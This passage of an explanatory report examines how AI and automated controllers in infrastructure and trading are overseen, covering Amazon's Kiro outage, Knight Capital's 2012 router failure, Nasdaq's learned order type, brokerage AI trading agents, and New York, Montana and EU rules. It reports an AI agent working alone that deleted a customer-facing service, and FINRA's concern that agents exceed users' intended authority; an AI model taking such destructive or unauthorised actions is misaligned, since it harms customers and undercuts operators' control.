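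Amazon says the role was too broad, and the employees say that engineers let an agent with staff permissions work alone. In both accounts, the agent's control came from its permissions. Giving it that control may not have felt like a decision to anyone involved. Somebody had given an engineer a role, probably with human work in mind, and later an engineer gave Kiro a task. Neither step required anyone to ask whether an AI agent should be able to delete a service that customers were using.

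TechTarget quotes Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, who thinks the access was wrong with or without AI. She says engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and certainly not without peer review. Following that rule would have stopped Kiro without Amazon needing a separate rule for AI agents.

### The safeguards Amazon added

Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after December but names only one of them, mandatory peer review for production access. This implies that some engineers could previously access production without peer review. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

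How much protection peer review gives depends on what the peer reviews. If a colleague approves each change, they would see the word "delete" and could refuse. If they approve only the engineer's access for the afternoon, the agent can do whatever the role allows during that time.

Kiro version 1.0 has since replaced a permission system that recognised trusted or forbidden commands by matching their text, according to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*. Text matching is easy to get around by accident, because a rule that blocks one deletion command may miss a script that does the same thing. In the new system, one rule can cover a whole type of action, such as reading files, whichever tool the agent uses. Company administrators can also forbid actions or require a prompt, separately from the user's settings, which gives someone other than the engineer a chance to refuse. These permissions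 don't replace narrow credentials, which AWS enforces even if Kiro's checks fail.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well any of this works. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an outage has "broad and significant customer impact". The October outage easily met that threshold, but the December one did not, and TechRadar reports that Amazon's internal report on it never became public. The December outage is known mainly because employees talked to a newspaper. The rule makes sense for customers who want to know why their service failed, but it also means that an agent can make a serious mistake on a minor system with no public record of it.

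### Retail outages and sign-off rules in 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Another, on 2 March, caused about 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. AWS was not involved.

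An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

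According to Amazon, this was a failure in advisory mode, and the engineer apparently didn't know that the source was out of date. Narrower permissions for the agent would have made no difference, because the engineer caused the damage using their own access. Amazon says its systems let the error spread further than it should have, so here too it blames the limits on the action more than the AI.

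Accounts differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) there was no such requirement. But Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had written to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

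Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If the rule applied to every change, with or without AI assistance, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still reviewing AI-assisted changes more closely than before.

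Reviewing every change twice takes a lot of engineers' time. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would occupy about 56 engineers full-time. Coding agents make it easy to produce more changes, and twice as many changes would need twice as many reviewers. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced what replaced the reset when the 90 days ended.

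## Automated trading: Knight Capital and Nasdaq's learned order type

Trading has the most developed rules for machines that act without a person approving each action, although stock markets are not physical equipment. A faulty program can trade so quickly that it ruins a firm before staff work out what is wrong, so the rules rely heavily on automatic limits.

When a program at the broker Knight Capital failed in 2012, a rule already required automatic limits, but the firm had none that could stop the program. In 2023, a regulator examined a learning system at the Nasdaq exchange for months before the system could affect anyone's orders. Brokers have since begun to let customers' own AI agents trade, and nobody has publicly reported a similar review of that decision.

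### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight, based in Jersey City, accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed stocks. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router failed.

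The fault began with an old feature called Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, Power Peg might send child orders for 100 shares at a time, while a counter tracked the shares bought and stopped the program at 500. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept buying past 500 shares, but nobody noticed because it wasn't in use.

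In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

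#### Forty-five minutes of orders

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 am on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

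Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained the fault, so the rollback, usually a sensible response to a bad software release, left Power Peg active on all eight servers.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7 percent of their value. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with a rival the following July.

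In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's trading, and some got better ones.

### The market access rule

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that:

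- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates
- allow only authorised people and accounts to use the trading system
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

Suppose a broker gives a trading firm a limit of $10 million, and the firm has already used $9.8 million of it. If the firm's program sends an order for $300,000, the broker's computer must reject it. The check applies to the order, so it is the same whether the program follows fixed rules or uses machine learning.

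The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial controls, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. A broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but the first broker remains responsible for them. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

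#### Why the rule didn't stop Knight

The rule leaves each broker to design its controls and judge whether they are good enough. Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

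| Control at Knight | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The router created the excess orders afterwards |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the best quote | It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated | Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order |
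| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits |

Senior staff saw a large position building on the screen when the market opened. But the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

An automatic limit could have stopped the router before anyone understood the problem. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million per second on average. At that rate, even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a 7 percent loss on those positions would have been $7 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such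 a control.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC found that the wording was an accidental drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Better wording would have changed little, because he was relying on reports from employees who had missed the gaps in those controls.

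Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster drill after the market reopened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss. The risk of such a loss was already a strong reason to have good controls, but Knight's managers evidently didn't see the danger clearly enough to act on it.

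### What European rules add

The European Union has regulated algorithmic trading in more detail since January 2018, under a law called MiFID II and a technical regulation called RTS 6. Like the American rule, RTS 6 requires automatic checks on the price and size of orders, but it goes further on how firms introduce trading software and how they stop it.

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it or substantially updating it. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the venues it can use. These rules exclude programs that only choose where to send an order. Knight's router also decided how to split orders, so the rules would probably have covered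 it.

Testing alone might not have prevented Knight's losses. The new code worked on seven servers, so it would presumably have passed a test on any machine where it was installed correctly. Knight needed a check that all eight live servers ran the same code. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review a material change before it reaches the live system, but that review could also have missed a mistake in copying the code to the servers.

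RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Most of the damage at Knight came from orders that had already executed and from the new ones the router kept sending. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped only if Knight had also shut down the router. Someone would have had to decide to do that, and Knight had no instructions telling staff when to disconnect from the market.

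A less well-known requirement in RTS 6 is more relevant to Knight's accident. Firms must limit how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly, and when it reaches that limit, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router averaged almost 1,500 trades per second, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds.

European firms must tell their regulator and the trading venue that they use algorithmic trading, and the regulator can demand details of their strategies, limits and tests. But neither the European nor the American rules require a regulator to approve a firm's algorithm before it trades. Regulators generally do that kind of prior review only for software that belongs to an exchange.

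### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

An American exchange must file changes to its trading rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. Nasdaq therefore needed the SEC's permission to let a learning system control part of how it handled customers' orders. No outside regulator appears to have had the chance to review and reject AI control of Google's cooling system or K-water's chemical dosing.

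The system applies to the Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, which Nasdaq introduced in 2018. Suppose the most any buyer will pay for a stock is $10.00 and the least any seller will accept is $10.04. An M-ELO trades at the midpoint, $10.02, so a buyer pays two cents less per share than the seller's price.

This buyer risks trading with someone faster who can tell that the price is about to fall. The faster trader sells to the buyer at $10.02, and a moment later the midpoint is $9.98. Traders call this price movement after a trade the mark-out. An M-ELO protects the buyer by waiting for a short holding period and then trading only with other orders that have also waited. If the price falls during the wait, the buyer gets the new midpoint. But a long wait can also make the buyer miss a good trade, which lowers the fill rate, the share of orders that go through.

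Nasdaq first set the holding period at half a second, then cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. Customers told Nasdaq that even this was sometimes longer than necessary. Nasdaq's AI researchers concluded that a shorter wait was enough when prices were stable, but that orders needed more protection when prices were volatile.

#### What the model can change

Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO uses reinforcement learning. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), researchers trained a neural network in a simulated market built from first-quarter 2022 data. They used 380 stocks and other securities, which accounted for about 67 percent of M-ELO trading.

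Every 30 seconds, the model reads 142 measurements for each security, such as how much the best prices have varied and how many participants are selling. It then keeps the holding period the same, or lengthens or shortens it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. Fixed rules limit the result and sometimes override it.

| Situation | Holding period | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| The market opens | 1.25 milliseconds | Fixed rule |
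| Normal trading | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds | The learned model |
| Unusually unstable prices | 12 milliseconds, for at least three-quarters of a second | Fixed rule |
| Trading resumes after a halt | 12 milliseconds until the next scheduled change | Fixed rule |
| The model sends no signal | 12 milliseconds until the signal returns at a scheduled change | Fixed rule |

The instability rule is simple enough to check by hand. Each time the best available prices change, it measures how far the midpoint has moved over the past three seconds. It compares this with a threshold chosen so that the security would have counted as unstable for about 1 percent of the previous trading day. In Nasdaq's example, the midpoint has moved within a five-cent range and the threshold is three cents, so the rule takes over and sets the holding period to 12 milliseconds.

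The model can't choose a price, buy anything or change the size of an order. It also can't change the holding period suddenly, because going from the shortest permitted period to the longest takes five changes, or at least two minutes. Investors who dislike the system can use other order types or exchanges. M-ELO trading made up about 0.12 percent of the value of US stock trading in July 2023.

In simulation, the learned holding periods raised the fill rate by 20.3 percent and reduced mark-outs by 11.4 percent. Nasdaq added these figures to claim a "combined" improvement of 31.7 percent, but the sum has no clear meaning because the two figures measure different things. Nasdaq compared the model with the old 10-millisecond wait, which is four times the longest wait the model can choose, so some of the improvement might have come from simply waiting less. Testing the model against a fixed wait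 of 1.25 milliseconds would show how much the learning added.

### What Nasdaq had to disclose

Nasdaq filed its proposal on 21 December 2022. It amended the filing twice and disclosed much more about the system before the SEC approved the proposal on 7 September 2023. Staff in the SEC's trading division signed the approval under authority the commissioners had delegated to them.

Nasdaq published and explained all 142 of the model's inputs. It also published the model's two goals, the permitted range of holding periods and a technical paper on how the researchers developed the model. Nasdaq promised to publish regular statistics on the order type's performance and on how often holding periods change, and it agreed to keep a copy of every version of the model for the SEC to examine. These records are better than those available for most learned controllers in power and water systems.

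Nasdaq retrains the model every week while the market is closed and uses the new version only if it performs better than the old one. Retraining can change the weight the model gives each input without new approval, but Nasdaq needs approval to change the inputs themselves, the range of holding periods, how much and how often the holding period changes, or the rules for unstable prices.

The SEC fixed the thresholds and let the learned logic change every week. The rule for North American grid protection schemes is almost the reverse, since their owners can usually change a threshold, but not the logic, without a new review. The SEC's approach suits a neural network better, because a reviewer can understand a ceiling of 2.5 milliseconds but would learn little from a weekly file of weights.

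Nasdaq must warn traders before using a retrained model if it expects fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10 percent or more. The threshold applies only to the change from the previous version, so four weekly updates that each raised the fill rate by 9 percent would raise it by 41 percent overall without requiring a warning. A second comparison with the version in use a year earlier would catch this drift.

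#### The objections

R. T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four letters, raised most of the objections described in the SEC's order. He argued that Nasdaq's first filing would set "a dangerously vague standard" for explaining complicated order types. Joseph Saluzzi of the trading firm Themis also wanted Nasdaq to reveal all the inputs. He pointed out that a rival exchange, IEX, had published detailed notes on how it calculated a similar protection.

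Nasdaq responded by publishing the list of inputs. Leuchtkafer replied that some of the descriptions were still confusing and that a technical paper was no substitute for a plain explanation. The SEC partly agreed, acknowledging that the model's full details were "not readily intelligible" for most purposes and that predicting a particular holding period would be immensely difficult. The commission approved the system anyway because the public could understand the model's goals, when it could act and the limits on what it could do.

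One of Leuchtkafer's objections was that the model exercised discretion. SEC rules require an exchange to handle orders by "established, non-discretionary methods", whereas a broker can use judgement. He argued that a model was using judgement if it might treat the same order differently in August than in May under identical market conditions. Nasdaq replied that the model was a mathematical formula and couldn't deviate from it. The SEC sided with Nasdaq because the model's methods are set before each trading day and stay the same until the next retraining.

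That answer is convincing for a single day but less so over several months. A customer can't work out why an order waited longer in August, because Nasdaq doesn't publish the weights. The SEC can investigate using the saved versions, so the model is open to review in a way that a human broker's judgement isn't. Whether its weekly changes count as discretion depends partly on how the term is defined. The tight limits matter more in practice, because even a very bad decision can change an order's wait by only a couple of milliseconds.

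Leuchtkafer also questioned Nasdaq's test for unfair treatment, which had left out the least active firms. Nasdaq then tested those firms. Their results varied more, but each firm's simulated fill rate stayed the same or improved. The SEC's summary of the second test doesn't give the firms' mark-outs, so some could have got more trades at worse prices. The SEC accepted the result as evidence that the system wasn't designed to discriminate unfairly.

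Another concern was that traders might manipulate the model. The SEC thought this would be difficult and unprofitable because the model uses so many inputs, many of them from the whole market, and Nasdaq promised to watch for it.

The order does not mention the SEC testing the model itself. SEC staff relied on Nasdaq's simulations, explanations and promises, much as a grid reliability coordinator relies on studies from a scheme's owner. The review was still valuable because people outside Nasdaq could object before the launch, which led the company to test more firms and give the public more information.

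### AI agents with brokerage accounts

In 2026 several brokers began letting AI agents place trades for ordinary customers. Public started offering its own agents in March, and Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi followed with similar products by the end of June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In Germany, the broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to major AI assistants.

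These agents have much more freedom than Nasdaq's model. Robinhood (2026) lets a customer connect an agent from another company, which can choose investments and trade without the customer approving each order. The agent can trade only with the money in a separate account that the customer opens for it. Robinhood notifies the customer after each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with a tap. At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood soon added options.

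The separate account is a useful operating limit because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If a customer deposits $500 and the agent buys shares with it, a mistake can't cost more than $500. The off switch is less reassuring. Robinhood advertises that customers can disconnect an agent at any time, but it warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and a customer who is asleep won't see the notification.

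The market access rule still covers these orders, so the broker that sends an order to an exchange must check it first. Those checks should catch an order much too large for the account, but they won't catch an agent that misreads a company's name and spends the $500 on the wrong stock.

Instructions can also be ambiguous even when the agent reads them correctly. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to reduce exposure if volatility increases dramatically, which leaves the agent to decide what counts as dramatic and how much to sell. The article describes tighter limits as an emerging standard, including caps on order size, a ban on trading with borrowed money and mandatory approval before selling long-term holdings.

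#### Who answers for the agent

Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. In June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress challenged this arrangement in a letter to the SEC. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had approved any of these services in advance, what limits it required, and whether using an outside agent reduced a broker's duties to its customer. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

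They asked for answers by 31 July. A blogger at elmerdata.ai found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). The SEC may have answered privately, and agencies don't always answer letters from members of the minority party, so the lack of a public reply doesn't show that the SEC had failed to examine the services.

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had already stated as a general principle that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, but that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. How this applies is clear enough when a broker supplies its own agent. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is much less clear when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects the two.

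Nasdaq needed months of public review before a model could adjust a wait of a few milliseconds, whereas Robinhood's customers can let a model decide what to buy. The difference is mostly legal, because exchanges must file their trading rules for public comment and brokers generally don't have to for a new feature. A mistake by an exchange also affects everyone who uses the order type, while one agent's mistake mainly affects one customer.

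That last point is weaker if many agents make the same mistake at once. Foster and Sherman ask whether agents trained on similar data could make price swings larger by all buying or selling at the same time. The numbers are still small. The Information reports that by early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts at Robinhood, which has 27.7 million customers, and were mostly using them to experiment. If each account held $1,000, the total would be $70 million, about 0.01 percent of the value of US shares traded on a typical day in July 2023. That much money could still move the share price of a small, rarely traded company, and a spending limit on each account would not prevent it.

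The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has been more specific than the SEC about the risks of agents. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned that agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that their reasoning could be hard to audit, according to The News International. FINRA returned to the subject in its next report. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027. These reports describe FINRA examiners' concerns but don't create new rules, so a broker doesn't need FINRA to approve a customer's agent before the agent starts trading.

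## Laws and rules on AI in infrastructure

The grid standard and the trading rules cover many kinds of automatic system, whether or not they use AI. Since 2024, lawmakers and regulators have begun writing rules specifically for AI in infrastructure. None of the four rules in the table lets an outside reviewer block an AI controller before it goes into operation.

| Rule | What triggers it | When it applies | Who reviews |
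|---|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting order (2026) | A utility uses AI | Twice a year, typically after the AI is in use | The state's utility regulator |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | AI that makes "consequential" decisions controls critical infrastructure | After deployment | Nobody |
| The EU's AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | AI is a safety component of infrastructure run by an operator that a government has named as critical | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 | The system's own supplier |
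| Joint guidance from CISA and allied agencies (2025) | An operator considers AI for operational technology | Before and after deployment | The operator, voluntarily |

### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission voted to make the state's utilities report on their AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) calls the order one of the first of its kind in the country. Each utility must explain how it uses AI and say whether its models are classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in 60 days, around mid-November.

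Utilities in the state use AI for inspections, outage management and customer service. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. The commission's concerns include privacy and false information generated by AI models. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would supply the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

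An inventory is a sensible first step because a regulator can't examine a controller it doesn't know about. But the type of model doesn't show what the model can do. Suppose two utilities each report "machine learning, used for voltage control", but one runs the model in advisory mode and the other in closed-loop control. Their entries would look the same, although only the second utility has handed over control. The News International's account mentions no requirement to separate advice from control. To separate them, the inventory would need only one more question, asking whether the software can change any equipment without a person approving the change.

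The timing is also a weakness, because a utility could give a model control the day after filing a report and not mention it for almost six months. At one change every five minutes, the model would have made more than 50,000 changes by then.

According to press reports, the order requires utilities to report their AI systems but not to ask permission to use them. The commission has some indirect power because it sets the rates that utilities charge. It could make an AI system less attractive by refusing to let the utility recover its cost from customers. But that would be a financial decision, and it would probably come after the system was already running.

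### Montana's missing off switch

Montana's law was much stronger when state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it. Anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have needed a risk policy, tested and reviewed every year, with a fallback that could keep the facility running without the AI.

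Montana legislators replaced the bill's original duties with a single sentence. Both versions appear in an amended draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also reports that the shutdown requirement was removed. The law in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the operator "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI risk framework.

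The words "after deploying" reverse the usual order, since an operator would normally want to know a controller's risks before connecting it to a dam or a substation. The law also sets no deadline, so if an AI controller caused an accident in its first week, the operator could argue that it had complied even if it had written nothing.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as passed, doesn't require anyone to file or review the policy, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one. A plan the operator prepared under federal requirements is enough, and the act doesn't require such a plan to discuss AI. The act's list of frameworks includes an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001.

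The original shutdown duty allowed "a reasonable amount of time", which was too vague, given that losses over just 45 minutes nearly ruined Knight Capital. Human control is also the wrong fallback for equipment that must react faster than a person can, such as a grid protection relay. A better version would have allowed a return to conventional automation and required the operator to state how long the switch takes. The yearly test would still have been useful. At Yokkaichi, people must take over the two valves if the AI stops, and a regular test would show whether they still can.

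#### Which systems the act covers

Montana's act defines AI as software based on machine learning, so it wouldn't cover fixed-rule programs like Knight's router or Amazon's DNS automation. The infrastructure duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act doesn't define "consequential decision." Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the same phrase for decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. If a Montana court read the phrase that way, the duty might not cover a system that opens and closes valves.

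One of several exemptions covers AI that performs a "narrow procedural task", and the owner of a controller that adjusts one setpoint could try to claim it. Another covers software that communicates in natural language to give information, make recommendations or generate content, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. This exemption fits a chatbot that advises an operator. An agent that sends commands to a pump fits less well, but a vendor could argue that the agent is the same product with an extra tool attached.

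#### A higher bar for other rules

The infrastructure clause is a small part of an act whose main purpose is to limit government. Under the act, state and local restrictions on the private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Restrictions include permits, tests and conditions, and computing includes software used for control.

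If a state agency required AI controllers at privately owned dams to get its approval before going live, an owner could challenge the requirement under the act. The agency would have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public, and it might well succeed because a dam failure can kill people. The amended draft also replaced the ability to shut down an AI system with the risk policy in its examples of a compelling interest. The list isn't exhaustive, so a shutdown rule remains possible, but it would be harder for the agency to defend than under the original bill.

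### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets demanding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier, which the act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it.

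Only this one of the four creates a binding duty to check a system before it takes control, and the duty applies to far fewer systems than the category's name suggests.

#### Purpose matters more than control

The EU amended the act in July 2026, partly to narrow what counts as a safety component. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not have a safety function.

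A model that writes a new setpoint for the cooling pump every five minutes to save electricity controls the equipment directly, but it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because its purpose is efficiency. A model that monitors for overheating and shuts the pump down before the motor burns out would have a safety function, even if it acted once a year.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, take the same approach. For infrastructure, the test is whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the installation. The table applies that test to several kinds of system, assuming each is run in Europe by an operator the government has named as critical. The fire alarm is the Commission's own example, and the other answers are estimates.

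| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |
| A learned controller that disconnects generators to prevent a line from overloading | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent damage and wider failure |
| AI that sets chemical doses for drinking water | Unclear | It saves chemicals, but the chlorine dose also protects health |
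| AI that adjusts data-centre cooling to save energy | Probably not | Its purpose is efficiency |
| Software that bids a battery into the electricity market | Probably not | Its purpose is revenue |
| A learned controller on a butadiene column | Not in this category | The list of infrastructure doesn't include chemical plants |

The examples in the Commission's draft aren't always consistent. AI that adjusts traffic lights counts as high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic flow doesn't, which suggests that control matters. But a translation tool for transport staff also counts as high-risk, though it controls nothing. So does a water-pressure sensor, yet the Commission excludes a robot that patrols a heating plant because it can only detect problems, not act on them. The draft also lists detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function, but gives two examples of maintenance prediction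 that fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission excludes both partly because other safeguards would keep working without the AI.

Suppliers will have to accept some of this uncertainty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

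#### When failure would be dangerous

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guidance, explains that a system with no safety purpose can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. This test could cover a dosing system that might send out unsafe water, however its supplier described it.

However, it is unclear how far the failure test reaches in infrastructure. The Commission's draft focuses on the protection that the AI itself provides, and it tells assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. The preamble to the July amendment discusses the purpose test at length but doesn't mention failure as a separate route. A supplier could cite both texts to argue that its controller falls outside the category.

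It is reasonable for rules to take backups into account, and doing so gives operators a reason to install them. But the Southwest blackout of 2011 shows the risk of relying too heavily on a backup that nobody has studied together with the rest of the system. The San Onofre scheme was meant as a "safety net", but San Diego would have kept its power if the scheme had not activated.

#### Which operators count

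According to the Commission's draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a member state has identified its operator as a critical entity under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet all of several conditions.

Suppose a supplier sells the same safety controller to two waterworks, one serving a large city and the other a small town. If the government has named only the city's operator as critical, only the city's controller is high-risk. The town's controller could make the same error with the same consequences for each customer, but it would affect fewer people.

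The supplier may not know which of its customers the government has named, because that status can be confidential. The Commission suggests that either the supplier meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or the operator demand compliance in its contract without explaining why. The second option gives the operator a useful chance to refuse a system, but it works only if someone in the purchasing department knows to ask for compliance.

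#### Keeping a person involved

The European classification also usually treats advisory mode and closed-loop control the same. The Commission won't let a supplier avoid the high-risk category by adding a person who approves the system's decisions, because this doesn't change the system's purpose. That is sensible, given what is known about approval fatigue.

The act makes a limited exception for systems that pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a later assessment or improve something that a person has already done. (Montana's exemptions use nearly the same wording.) A supplier that relies on the act's exception must write down its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them.

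The Commission also tries to stop suppliers from dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. If one AI agent reads the sensors, another recommends an action and a third carries it out, the Commission would assess the three together. This could matter a great deal for plants run by several agents, where no single agent appears to make the decision.

#### The supplier checks its own system

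Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system for infrastructure must assess the system itself, without an outside assessor, before selling it or putting it into service. Article 27 requires many organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they use it, but exempts those using infrastructure systems. Article 49 requires infrastructure systems to be registered with national authorities, whereas most other high-risk systems are registered in an EU database that is largely open to the public.

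Keeping the infrastructure list private may be justified on security grounds, since it could help attackers choose targets. But outsiders will find it hard to learn which systems exist, and the AI Act does not require anyone outside the supplier to approve one before it goes live. A national grid protection scheme in North America gets more independent scrutiny than a European safety controller would under the AI Act alone, though other European laws on electricity, water or machinery may require their own approvals.

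Authorities can also act once a system is on the market, including by ordering its supplier to withdraw it. National regulators will usually do this. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible instead when one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The Office might therefore supervise an American cloud company that used its own model to protect its European data centres.

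#### Dates

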